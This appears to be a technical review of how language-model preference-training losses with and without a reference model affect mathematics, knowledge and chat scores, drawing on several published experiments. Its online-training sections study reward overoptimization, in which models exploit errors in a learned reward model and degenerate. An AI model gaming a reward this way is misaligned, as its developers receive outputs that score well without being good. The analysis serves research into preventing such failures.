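The pattern on Llama-3-8B is almost reversed. Every loss with a likelihood term lowered the score, and all the others except R-DPO raised it. MMLU stayed within one point of the starting score for every loss on both models, so the two studies agree on MMLU.

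The disagreement over SimPO and DPO probably comes from the scoring. On the other tests, the two groups' models are hard to tell apart:

| Llama-3-8B after SimPO | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| GSM8K | 31.5 | 52.5 |

Two models that match this closely on chat and multiple-choice questions are unlikely to differ by 21 points in real mathematical ability. The DPO models also match on the other tests but differ by 16 points on GSM8K. Qu and colleagues also ran the checkpoints released with the SimPO paper through their own evaluation and report "highly similar results". They don't say exactly what the results were similar to, and they don't print the scores that would settle it. If they mean their own scores, the same weights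 scored about 31% under one evaluation and about 52% under another, and much of the best-known evidence for a loss of mathematics would be a scoring problem.

Qu and colleagues also found this kind of reversal on Arena-Hard. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the released Llama-3-8B checkpoints because OpenAI had retired the original judge. In the original results, the starting model scored 3.3%, DPO 15.9% and SimPO 23.4%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the starting model scored 26.4%, ahead of SimPO at 20.1% and DPO at 16.3%.

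For ORPO, the trained models themselves seem to differ. In the newer study, ORPO on Llama-3-8B also lost 5 points on ARC and finished slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues used one learning rate for every loss, which may not have suited ORPO, and they were mainly interested in a new method of their own. Their ORPO scores are weak evidence that a likelihood term harms mathematics, though they do show that the term won't make up for poor tuning.

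### Training on mathematics pairs

The studies above trained models on general chat data and then measured their mathematical ability. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on mathematics, which tests how well a model learns a skill with each loss rather than how well it retains one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 78,000 worked solutions, then trained them on about 53,000 preference pairs.

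The design is fairer than most because every loss started from the same fine-tuned model and got its own search over four learning rates and at least six values of $\beta$. The search for SimPO covered eleven values of $\beta$ and at least six ratios of margin to $\beta$, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain its results. The version of ORPO tested here drops the likelihood term and adds a constant $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in log-odds between the two responses. It still has no reference model. The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on GSM8K, on MATH500 (harder problems) and on average over six benchmarks.

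| Training | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: mean of six | 14B: GSM8K | 14B: MATH500 | 14B: mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 71.6 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 83.0 | 50.1 | 30.2 | 87.3 | 54.7 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 82.4 | 48.7 | 30.0 | 86.6 | 54.2 | 32.3 |
| ORPO, no likelihood term | 83.0 | 48.8 | 29.7 | 86.9 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 78.9 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 31.5 |

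Every loss improved the models greatly, and the differences between losses were small by comparison. SimPO was the weakest of the four on average at both sizes. Its deficit on GSM8K was 4.0 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. Most of the larger model's remaining gap in the average came from one benchmark, MinervaMath (18.2% vs. 23.7% for DPO). ORPO, which also lacks a reference model here, matched DPO almost exactly, so the missing reference alone does not explain SimPO's weaker results.

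Scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between the four random seeds. These were probably seeds for sampling answers, though, so the variation doesn't measure how much scores would differ after a second training run.

ORPO's best $\beta$ for the 7-billion-parameter model was surprisingly low, at 0.001. At that value, even a gap of 10 in log-odds lowers a pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.498. The weight therefore hardly changes during training, much as in the unlikelihood baseline that produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues. The ORPO model still scored 83% on GSM8K, so a shrinking weight can't always be necessary, at least for one careful pass through the data.

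Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between DPO's probability ratios and ORPO's odds matters little. They find that whether the loss compares the two responses or scores each separately matters more. Comparing them worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the larger Qwen model, but made little difference at 3 billion parameters. The reference-based losses DPO and IPO did have higher win rates than SimPO and ORPO when the starting model had been fine-tuned on only 1% to 5% of the usual amount of data.

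Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured KL divergence, using sampled responses. They trained with both kinds of loss from the same starting models, so their comparison is closer to a matched one than those in the earlier discussion of drift. The odds-based losses moved the model away from its starting point even at high values of $\beta$, where DPO hardly moves it. This is expected without a reference model, and it didn't lead to consistently worse answers.

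### Tülu 3 and smaller models

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares losses that its developers were considering for their own models. They trained an early version of Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback with DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and compared average benchmark scores. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model. SimPO averaged 51.8 with $\beta$ at 2 and 52.9 with $\beta$ at 10.

Length-normalized DPO and SimPO both average over tokens and differ mainly in that the first uses a reference model and the second a fixed margin, so the result is some of the better evidence for keeping the reference. It conflicts with the chat results of Meng and colleagues, in which SimPO outperformed length-normalized DPO on both Mistral models. An average over many benchmarks can favour a different loss than a chat test does, and it doesn't measure mathematics separately. Ordinary DPO also failed to improve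 on the starting version, so having a reference model was not enough by itself to produce a gain.

Model size may matter too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared losses on models of several sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4% on GSM8K, and the three losses that use a reference model scored 52.2% (IPO), 51.2% (KTO) and 49.1% (DPO). SimPO, which does not use one, scored 38.7%. This gap is the clearest result in favour of a reference model for mathematics. The order changed at 7 billion parameters, where SFT scored 76.4% and DPO 83.9%. SimPO improved by 78.9 points over its score at 3 billion parameters, so it must also have passed SFT.

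The paper attributes the jump to scale, because the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in that comparison both used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But DPO scored only 16.0% at 3 billion parameters with LoRA, far below the 49.1% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so something other than scale must have lowered the larger model's score. Formatting is again a possible cause, because the paper counts only strict matches with the expected answer. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the spread among five methods at 1.5 billion parameters was 0.54 points instead of 19.3. Small models may solve too few of those problems for the choice of loss to affect scores noticeably.

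There is less evidence about the kinds of work that current models do most. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, but limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. On the 2024 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 2.9% to 0.8% during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training with any of the four losses in the table above recovered only part of that drop, raising the score to between 1.1% and 1.3%. A brief search found no matched comparison of DPO and SimPO on coding or on long chains of reasoning, where outputs are longer and a small change in style or stopping behaviour has more chances to cause an error.

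## Learning rate, likelihood term and starting model as substitutes for the reference

After Meng and colleagues released SimPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they received extensive feedback that the models had become worse at tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. To investigate, they trained the same starting model again at lower learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so a low rate may keep a model near its starting point even without a reference model in the loss. Adding a likelihood term to the loss might do the same, and preference training may damage some starting models less than others.

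### Halving the learning rate

These are the results, in percent, with the released model in the last row:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

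At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the model achieved two-thirds of the released model's gain in win rate and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the rate added 9.1 points of win rate but lowered GSM8K by another 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. Meng and colleagues tested no rates in between, so it's unclear whether the scores fall gradually or abruptly as the rate rises.

A low learning rate limits how far the parameters can move. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at every step, so halving the rate over the same number of steps roughly halves the greatest distance any parameter can move. This limit is cruder than a KL penalty because it restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. It applies to DPO in the same way.

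SimPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, but the model still lost 21 points on GSM8K at the higher learning rate. With the settings for this model, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, the target gap is only 0.3 in average log-probability per token, and a pair's weight drops below 5% once the gap reaches 0.6.

Some of that loss may come from how the models present their answers. The scores in the table come from ZeroEval, a test suite that gives models no worked examples. Meng and colleagues also tested what appears to be the same released model with five worked examples in the prompt. Its GSM8K score then fell by 13.0 points instead of 21.1, and its MMLU score by 0.6 instead of 6.8. ZeroEval requires models to write out their reasoning and answer, which the usual five-example version of MMLU doesn't. The model may therefore have kept most of its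 knowledge but become worse at giving answers in the expected form.

Results on MATH, a harder mathematics test, support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' set-up and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 26.9% to 25.0% after SimPO and to 25.8% after DPO. If SimPO had destroyed much of the model's mathematical ability, the score should have fallen further. Whether the ability is lost matters less to someone using the model, who gets a worse answer either way.

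The learning-rate experiment has no DPO run, so it can't show whether a reference model would have prevented the losses at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. The five-example results provide partial evidence. On the same preference data, DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 54.5%, slightly below SimPO's 55.7%, though it left MMLU unchanged. DPO runs at each of the three learning rates would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published them.

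### The same learning rates on Gemma 2

Meng and colleagues then tried Gemma-2-9B-it, using the same prompts and the same reward model to rank its responses. This time they included DPO.

| Gemma-2-9B-it | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
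| SimPO, learning rate $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

The learning rate that lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 21 points did not lower Gemma's. A GSM8K score near 88% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the differences in Gemma's GSM8K column could all be chance. SimPO and DPO preserved mathematics and knowledge equally well, and SimPO had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

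This is a direct comparison of training with and without a reference, but it is a weak test of whether the reference protects a model, because neither method did any damage. The two experiments do show that the starting model can matter more than the learning rate. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 checkpoints but don't explain it.

Gemma made almost all of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 at the lowest learning rate tested, while Llama's win rate was still rising at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. A model that needs larger changes to reach the same chat performance has more opportunity to lose other capabilities, but a comparison of two models can't establish that this explains the difference between them.

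A resilient starting model is the protection with the least downside for a developer, because it doesn't reduce the chat gain. However, no known measurement can identify such a model in advance. In practice, a developer can train at two or three learning rates and run the mathematics tests each time.

### Adding a likelihood term to SimPO

A likelihood term directly helps keep the chosen response's probability from falling. Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares the result with other losses they trained on the same data. The GSM8K evaluation used five worked examples.

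| Training | Reference model | Likelihood term | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | yes | no | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| KTO | yes | no | 34.1 | 66.4 |
| SimPO | no | no | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO with likelihood term | no | yes | 41.4 | 64.1 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 38.1 | 66.7 |
| CPO | no | yes | 34.1 | 67.8 |

Adding the likelihood term recovered 8.4 of the 13.0 points (65%) that SimPO had lost on GSM8K, but it gave up 12.3 of the 27.7 points (44%) that SimPO had gained on AlpacaEval 2. Halving the learning rate looks like a better trade-off, since it avoided about 93% of the GSM8K loss and gave up about a third of the chat gain. The comparison is rough because the GSM8K scores come from different versions of the test. A smaller weight on the likelihood term might have done better.

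The likelihood term did little to improve the other benchmarks. MMLU rose from 66.5% to 66.7%, while ARC fell from 66.6% to 63.8% and TruthfulQA from 63.9% to 60.5%. SimPO had raised both ARC and TruthfulQA above the starting model's scores, so the term undid some useful changes along with the harmful one. A likelihood term also doesn't reliably prevent the drop in GSM8K. RRHF has one, and its GSM8K score still fell to 58.7% on the same data.

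The source of the chosen responses helps to explain both the benefit and the drawback. Here, each chosen response was the best of five from the starting model, so raising its probability pulls the trained model back towards the starting model. Under the approximation that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used for DPO, making such responses more probable is the same as reducing the forward KL divergence from the starting model. Choosing the best of five changes the target only modestly, because a response is at most five times as likely to be chosen as to be sampled in a single draw. The likelihood term therefore had much of the effect of a reference model.

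This also limits what the model can learn from the likelihood term. By imitating the best of its own five answers, it can at most learn to give answers of that quality more reliably. SimPO's comparison can push the model further by widening the difference between the best and worst answers, but the likelihood term counteracts this.

When the chosen responses come from other models, as in UltraFeedback's original data, the likelihood term pulls the trained model towards those models instead of its starting point.

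### The same repair with the reference model in place

Researchers have also added likelihood terms to DPO, which would be unnecessary if the reference model already protected the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did this for mathematics. They started from Llama-2-70B-chat and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Their loss for each pair was

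$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1. Here are the GSM8K scores after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1 |

DPO with the likelihood term beat both DPO alone and SFT alone by a wide margin, so neither explains the result by itself. Running SFT first and then DPO didn't work, because the DPO stage can lower the probability of the chosen solutions after SFT has raised it. Pang and colleagues found that the chosen solutions became less probable during plain DPO training, most clearly after SFT, but more probable when the likelihood term was added. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept widening in all of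 these runs.

A fairly weak likelihood term was enough. For a 200-token solution, it pushes the total log-probability up with a weight of $1/200$, or 0.005. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen solution up and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.05 each, so the likelihood term adds about a tenth to the upward push. Its share grows later because DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the two solutions widens, while the likelihood term's weight stays constant.

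Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with new solutions from each trained model, using the previous round's model as the reference. The score rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, so the later gains didn't come only from more data.

The likelihood term did not hurt performance here because the chosen solutions reach the right answer and so are worth imitating. In chat, the chosen response is only the better of two, and the term hurts performance even with a reference model. When Zhao and colleagues added a likelihood term to length-normalized DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.3% to 39.9%. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge instead of GPT-4, it fell by only one point.

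DPO-Positive is a more selective repair, which Pal and colleagues developed for their Smaug models. Liu and colleagues describe it in their survey as DPO with a penalty that keeps the log-probability of preferred responses high. In the earlier notation, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\rho_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

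The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, and it grows as the probability falls below that level. In the earlier example where both probabilities fell, the chosen response lost 50 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 240. These changes lower the DPO loss, but once the penalty is added, they lower it only if $\lambda$ is below 3.8.

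DPO-Positive sets the minimum that DPO lacks and leaves the model free to learn above it. But that minimum is the reference model's own probability for the response, so adding it to SimPO would require the reference model again, or at least its stored scores. The likelihood term needs no reference and is easy to adopt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives DPO plus an equally weighted likelihood loss as a ready-made setting in TRL, a popular open-source training library.

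### Putting a reference back into SimPO

Two groups have gone the other way and returned a reference model to a SimPO-like loss. Zhao and colleagues treat SimPO's fixed margin as an imaginary reference model that prefers the chosen response by the same amount in every pair. Their method, RainbowPO, mixes this with the real one:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big] - a\,\beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big] - (1-a)\,\gamma\Big)$$

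Here $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average log-probability per token under the reference model. Setting $a = 0$ gives SimPO, and $a = 1$ gives length-normalized DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, moving from length-normalized DPO to a mixture raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.3% to 47.5%.

That gain is measured against DPO, so it shows the effect of adding a margin to a method that already has a reference. Measuring what the reference adds requires a comparison with SimPO, which has a margin but no reference. Zhao and colleagues report that an intermediate $a$ beat both extremes. But after three passes through the data, their best-tuned SimPO model reached 48.4%, and the mixture reached 48.5% once they had adjusted the learning-rate warm-up, so the reference added only 0.1 percentage points.

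RainbowPO's final score was higher, at 51.7%, and the last increase came from using the reference model differently. The method scales each pair's reward difference according to how uncertain the reference model was about the two responses. The reference model is then used for information about the pair, and no longer as a model to stay close to.

RainbowPO also gained more than SimPO from repeated data. Going from one pass to three raised RainbowPO's win rate from 48.1% to 51.7% and DPO's from 38.0% to 43.7%, while SimPO's rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%. A reference model may make it safer to reuse a small dataset, but Zhao and colleagues say they can't explain the difference, and they retuned DPO and SimPO between the two comparisons. They leave tests of reasoning to future work, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the mixture preserves mathematical ability.

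*AlphaDPO* keeps SimPO's average-likelihood reward but adjusts the target margin $\gamma$ for each pair. It computes DPO's reward gap, $\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]$, standardizes it across the dataset, and adds a multiple of the result to $\gamma$. The target is therefore highest for pairs on which the model has already moved furthest from the reference in the preferred direction, whereas DPO stops widening the gap once it is large enough. Surprisingly, the measured KL divergence was no higher than SimPO's.

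The improvement in win rate was modest but consistent:

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 72.4 | 73.4 |

Variants of the method suggest that the reference model accounts for only part of the gain. With the stronger reward model, a margin that depended only on the trained model's probabilities reached 57.2%, about half of the gain. A margin that depended only on the reference reached 56.3%, and reversing the sign of the reference's contribution also gave 56.3%. If the gain depended on the reference model's assessment of each pair, reversing it should have lowered the result. On Mistral the reversed version was better, at 32.2% compared with 28.6%.

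Training can also fail in a new way, with the model reducing its loss by changing the target margin. AlphaDPO prevents this by treating the margin as a constant at each step. Without this, the win rate on Llama fell to 2.7%, compared with 24.0% for the starting model.

Neither method's results give much reason to restore the reference model for protection. Both methods improve chat scores by a few points at most, and their main comparisons omit tests that would reveal lost mathematical ability or knowledge.

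### Mathematics data, mixed data and low-rank adapters

If training on general chat data makes a model worse at mathematics, preference pairs about mathematics might prevent this. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO's loss on 30,000 such pairs, built from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Some pairs contrast whole solutions. Others share the same correct opening steps and differ only from the first doubtful or miscalculated step, so that training doesn't also lower the probability of the good steps before a mistake.

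Even after eight passes through the data, the model's score rose from 79.4% to 80.3% on GSM8K and from 30.0% to 31.2% on MATH. But Meng and colleagues' model lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K at this learning rate with general data, so the low rate may explain most of the difference. A run on mathematics pairs at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ would be more informative.

Lin also compared loss functions on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which started at 81.7% on GSM8K. It scored 81.9% after DPO, 82.1% after SimPO and 83.4% after the full method with step-level pairs. The gap between DPO and SimPO is far smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points. This agrees with the larger experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, in which models trained on mathematics pairs improved greatly with every loss function. Training on such pairs seems to prevent the decline in mathematical ability with or without a reference model.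 However, someone has to collect problems with checkable answers for each ability worth keeping, and Lin didn't measure the effect on chat.

Mixing in general data can help a model keep its general abilities when training has a narrow purpose. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to teach models new facts, and half of its training data was general preference pairs. Across six benchmarks that included GSM8K and MMLU, the average score changed by 0.008 points in the preference stage, and every variant of the loss stayed within measurement error. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the general data from that of the method.

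Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are another possible limit on drift. For each weight matrix, they train only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the trainable values from about 16.8 million to 131,000, which also saves memory. The low rank restricts the directions in which a model can move but not the distance, because nothing bounds the values in the thin matrices. An adapter therefore doesn't replace a KL penalty, even in principle.

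There is little evidence on how well adapters substitute for a reference model. Liu and colleagues mention OFS-DPO, which uses two adapters learning at different speeds to reduce forgetting when preference data keeps arriving. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained SimPO with and without adapters and then measured mathematics or knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter model that scored 16.0% on GSM8K after DPO had both an adapter and a reference model, so using both does not guarantee that a model keeps its mathematical ability.

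## Training on the model's own samples without a reference

Errors in the reward are more dangerous in online training because the model writes the responses that the reward scores. Suppose a reward model gives top scores to one kind of bad summary, which the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts. A fixed dataset of 50,000 responses would contain about five of these summaries, too few to matter much. In online training, each one the model writes gets a high score, which makes the next one more likely. If their share of the model's output doubled thirteen times, it would rise from one in 10,000 to about four in five.

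The KL penalty in RLHF exists partly to prevent this, so online training is a harder test of whether a model can be trained without a reference.

### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün ran such a test on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, and a learned reward model scored the summaries. The reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, compares each sample's score with the average score of other samples for the same prompt. After training, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

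Some runs had the usual KL penalty. Others had an entropy bonus instead, because SimPO's loss approximately follows from an objective with such a bonus. If $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, the two rewards are

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The standard $\beta$ for the KL penalty was 0.05, and the entropy runs covered six values from 0.01 to 0.5. The starting 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 30–35%.

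| Model | Added to the reward | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty | $10^{-6}$ | win rate of 50–55% when well tuned |
| 1B | entropy bonus | $10^{-6}$ | overoptimized at every $\beta$ |
| 1B | entropy bonus | $10^{-7}$ | win rate near 50% |
| 1B | nothing | $10^{-7}$ | win rate near 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | $10^{-6}$ | strong win rate |
| 2.8B | entropy bonus | $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | never beat the starting model |

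The low learning rate explains the smallest model's success, since the model did about as well with no bonus. The bonus may even have been harmful, since it shrank and then stayed stable in the successful runs but grew in those that overoptimized. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, while KL-penalized training succeeded in the same number of steps at a rate 20 times higher.

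In a well-tuned KL-penalized run, the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then grew very slowly. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing, almost linearly for the 1-billion-parameter model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model followed a similar path and ended at nearly the same divergence, but it collapsed while the smaller model did not. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's divergence also grew roughly linearly, but the model did not collapse immediately. A KL limit that suits one model could therefore be too loose for another, as in the offline DPO experiments.

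Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive versions of each model. It stayed bounded under the KL penalty, even in a run whose penalty was too weak to prevent overoptimization, but kept growing under the entropy bonus. Tighter clipping, which limits how much one batch of samples can change each token's probability, didn't help. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized with the clipping range cut from 0.2 to 0.0001.

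Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty pulls the model back as it drifts, while the entropy bonus doesn't. Suppose a 50-token piece of nonsense has a log-probability of −300 under the starting model, and the trained model now writes it one time in ten. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the KL penalty lowers its reward by about 14.9. Training rescales the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of about one, so hardly any scoring error could offset this penalty. The entropy bonus adds 0.002 to the reward, the same as for a good summary of equal length that the model wrote equally often. A model can also increase this bonus by writing less predictable text.

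The comparison isn't exact, because the KL penalty sums over tokens and the entropy bonus averages over them. For a 50-token summary, even the largest bonus puts a weight of 0.01 on the log-probability, compared with 0.05 for the penalty. A stronger bonus still wouldn't pull the model towards the starting model, so it probably wouldn't have fixed these runs.

A further experiment reversed the sign of the entropy term, which turns the reward into

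$$r_\phi(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Çağatan and Akgün describe this as minimizing entropy, but the added term is also exactly SimPO's average-likelihood reward. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether a model will exploit that reward when it generates its own text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ at 0.05 or 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with that of KL-penalized training. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved stably. With $\beta$ below 0.05 its reward stopped rising, and at 0.1 or above it eventually overoptimized.

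Predictable filler, as in the earlier example, could explain why larger values of $\beta$ led to failure, but Çağatan and Akgün don't describe what the failing models wrote, and a 53-token limit leaves little room for filler. The result shows that the average-likelihood term isn't a dependable substitute for the KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the model exploited the average-likelihood term.

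### How different online and offline training really are

Çağatan and Akgün argue that SimPO succeeds offline because the dataset limits training to familiar responses and the fixed target margin partly replaces the reference model. Online training with an entropy bonus has neither protection. They don't think a low learning rate fully explains SimPO's success, because SimPO used a higher rate than DPO in one of Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 settings.

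The dataset is a more convincing explanation than the margin. Çağatan and Akgün themselves note that SimPO can perform comparably to DPO with a margin of zero, and larger margins made their failing SimPO runs worse. RLOO also has no equivalent of SimPO's shrinking weight, because it compares new samples with each other and some nearly always score above the average.

Even so, their experiments show less contrast between offline and online training than they suggest. They tested both on the same task with a 1-billion-parameter model. The offline SimPO runs described earlier overoptimized at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but SimPO did well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Online training with an entropy bonus also failed at $10^{-6}$ but did well at $10^{-7}$. DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning are both known to work at $10^{-6}$, so removing the reference seems to have lowered this model's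 usable learning rate roughly five- to tenfold in both settings.

The case that online training is worse therefore rests on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train with SimPO. They also never applied SimPO's loss to pairs that the model sampled as it learned, which would be a more direct test.

In both offline and online training, the responses' log-probabilities fell steeply as the models overoptimized. The score that a developer watches is misleading offline because it never covers the model's own answers. Online, it does cover them, but the model may have learned to write answers that get undeserved scores.

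Çağatan and Akgün tested one family of small models on one task, used an automated judge, and ran each setting once. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six values of $\beta$, so a bad random seed probably wasn't the cause. An unusually exploitable reward model could have been, since it would affect every run without a KL penalty. It might also explain why the middle-sized model fared worst.

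### Rewards that a program can check

Developers of reasoning models often train online without a KL penalty. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ responses to each problem and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

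Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The original algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed that penalty. It justifies this in two sentences, arguing that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but learning to produce long chains of reasoning requires a large move, so the restriction is unnecessary. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Trained this way, the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO.

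This shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. The paper reports the score after adding each technique in turn, but doesn't include removing the penalty as a step. The researchers also tested only mathematics, so any loss of other abilities would not have shown up. Later recipes also dropped the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), for very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

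Dropping the reference model is safer with a checkable reward than in preference training. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the trained model drifts, but a program that compares a final answer with the known one is about as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, which reduces mistakes in reading the answer.

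With a right-or-wrong reward, a problem also stops changing the model once all 16 responses to it are correct, because their rewards are equal. If only 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A learned reward model would still give 16 equally good responses slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation would make those differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

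However, the check covers only the final answer, so it can't detect that a model has become worse at conversation or has forgotten facts the problems don't need. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the KL penalty the objective doesn't refer to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

Other developers have kept a small KL penalty. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. They set the KL coefficient to 0.0001 and found that the penalty stabilized training and helped keep the model's samples varied. They argue that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning. Their model could already write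 coherent reasoning, and training without the penalty could damage that ability.

As training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the model stopped improving. The researchers therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model being trained, and restarted the optimizer each time. One of these resets restored the model's coding performance after a sharp drop, though restarting the optimizer may have contributed to the recovery.

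The general penalty on drift didn't prevent degeneration either. During the third stage of training, responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to produce the end-of-sequence token. The researchers fixed this with a reward that penalized responses that didn't end properly.

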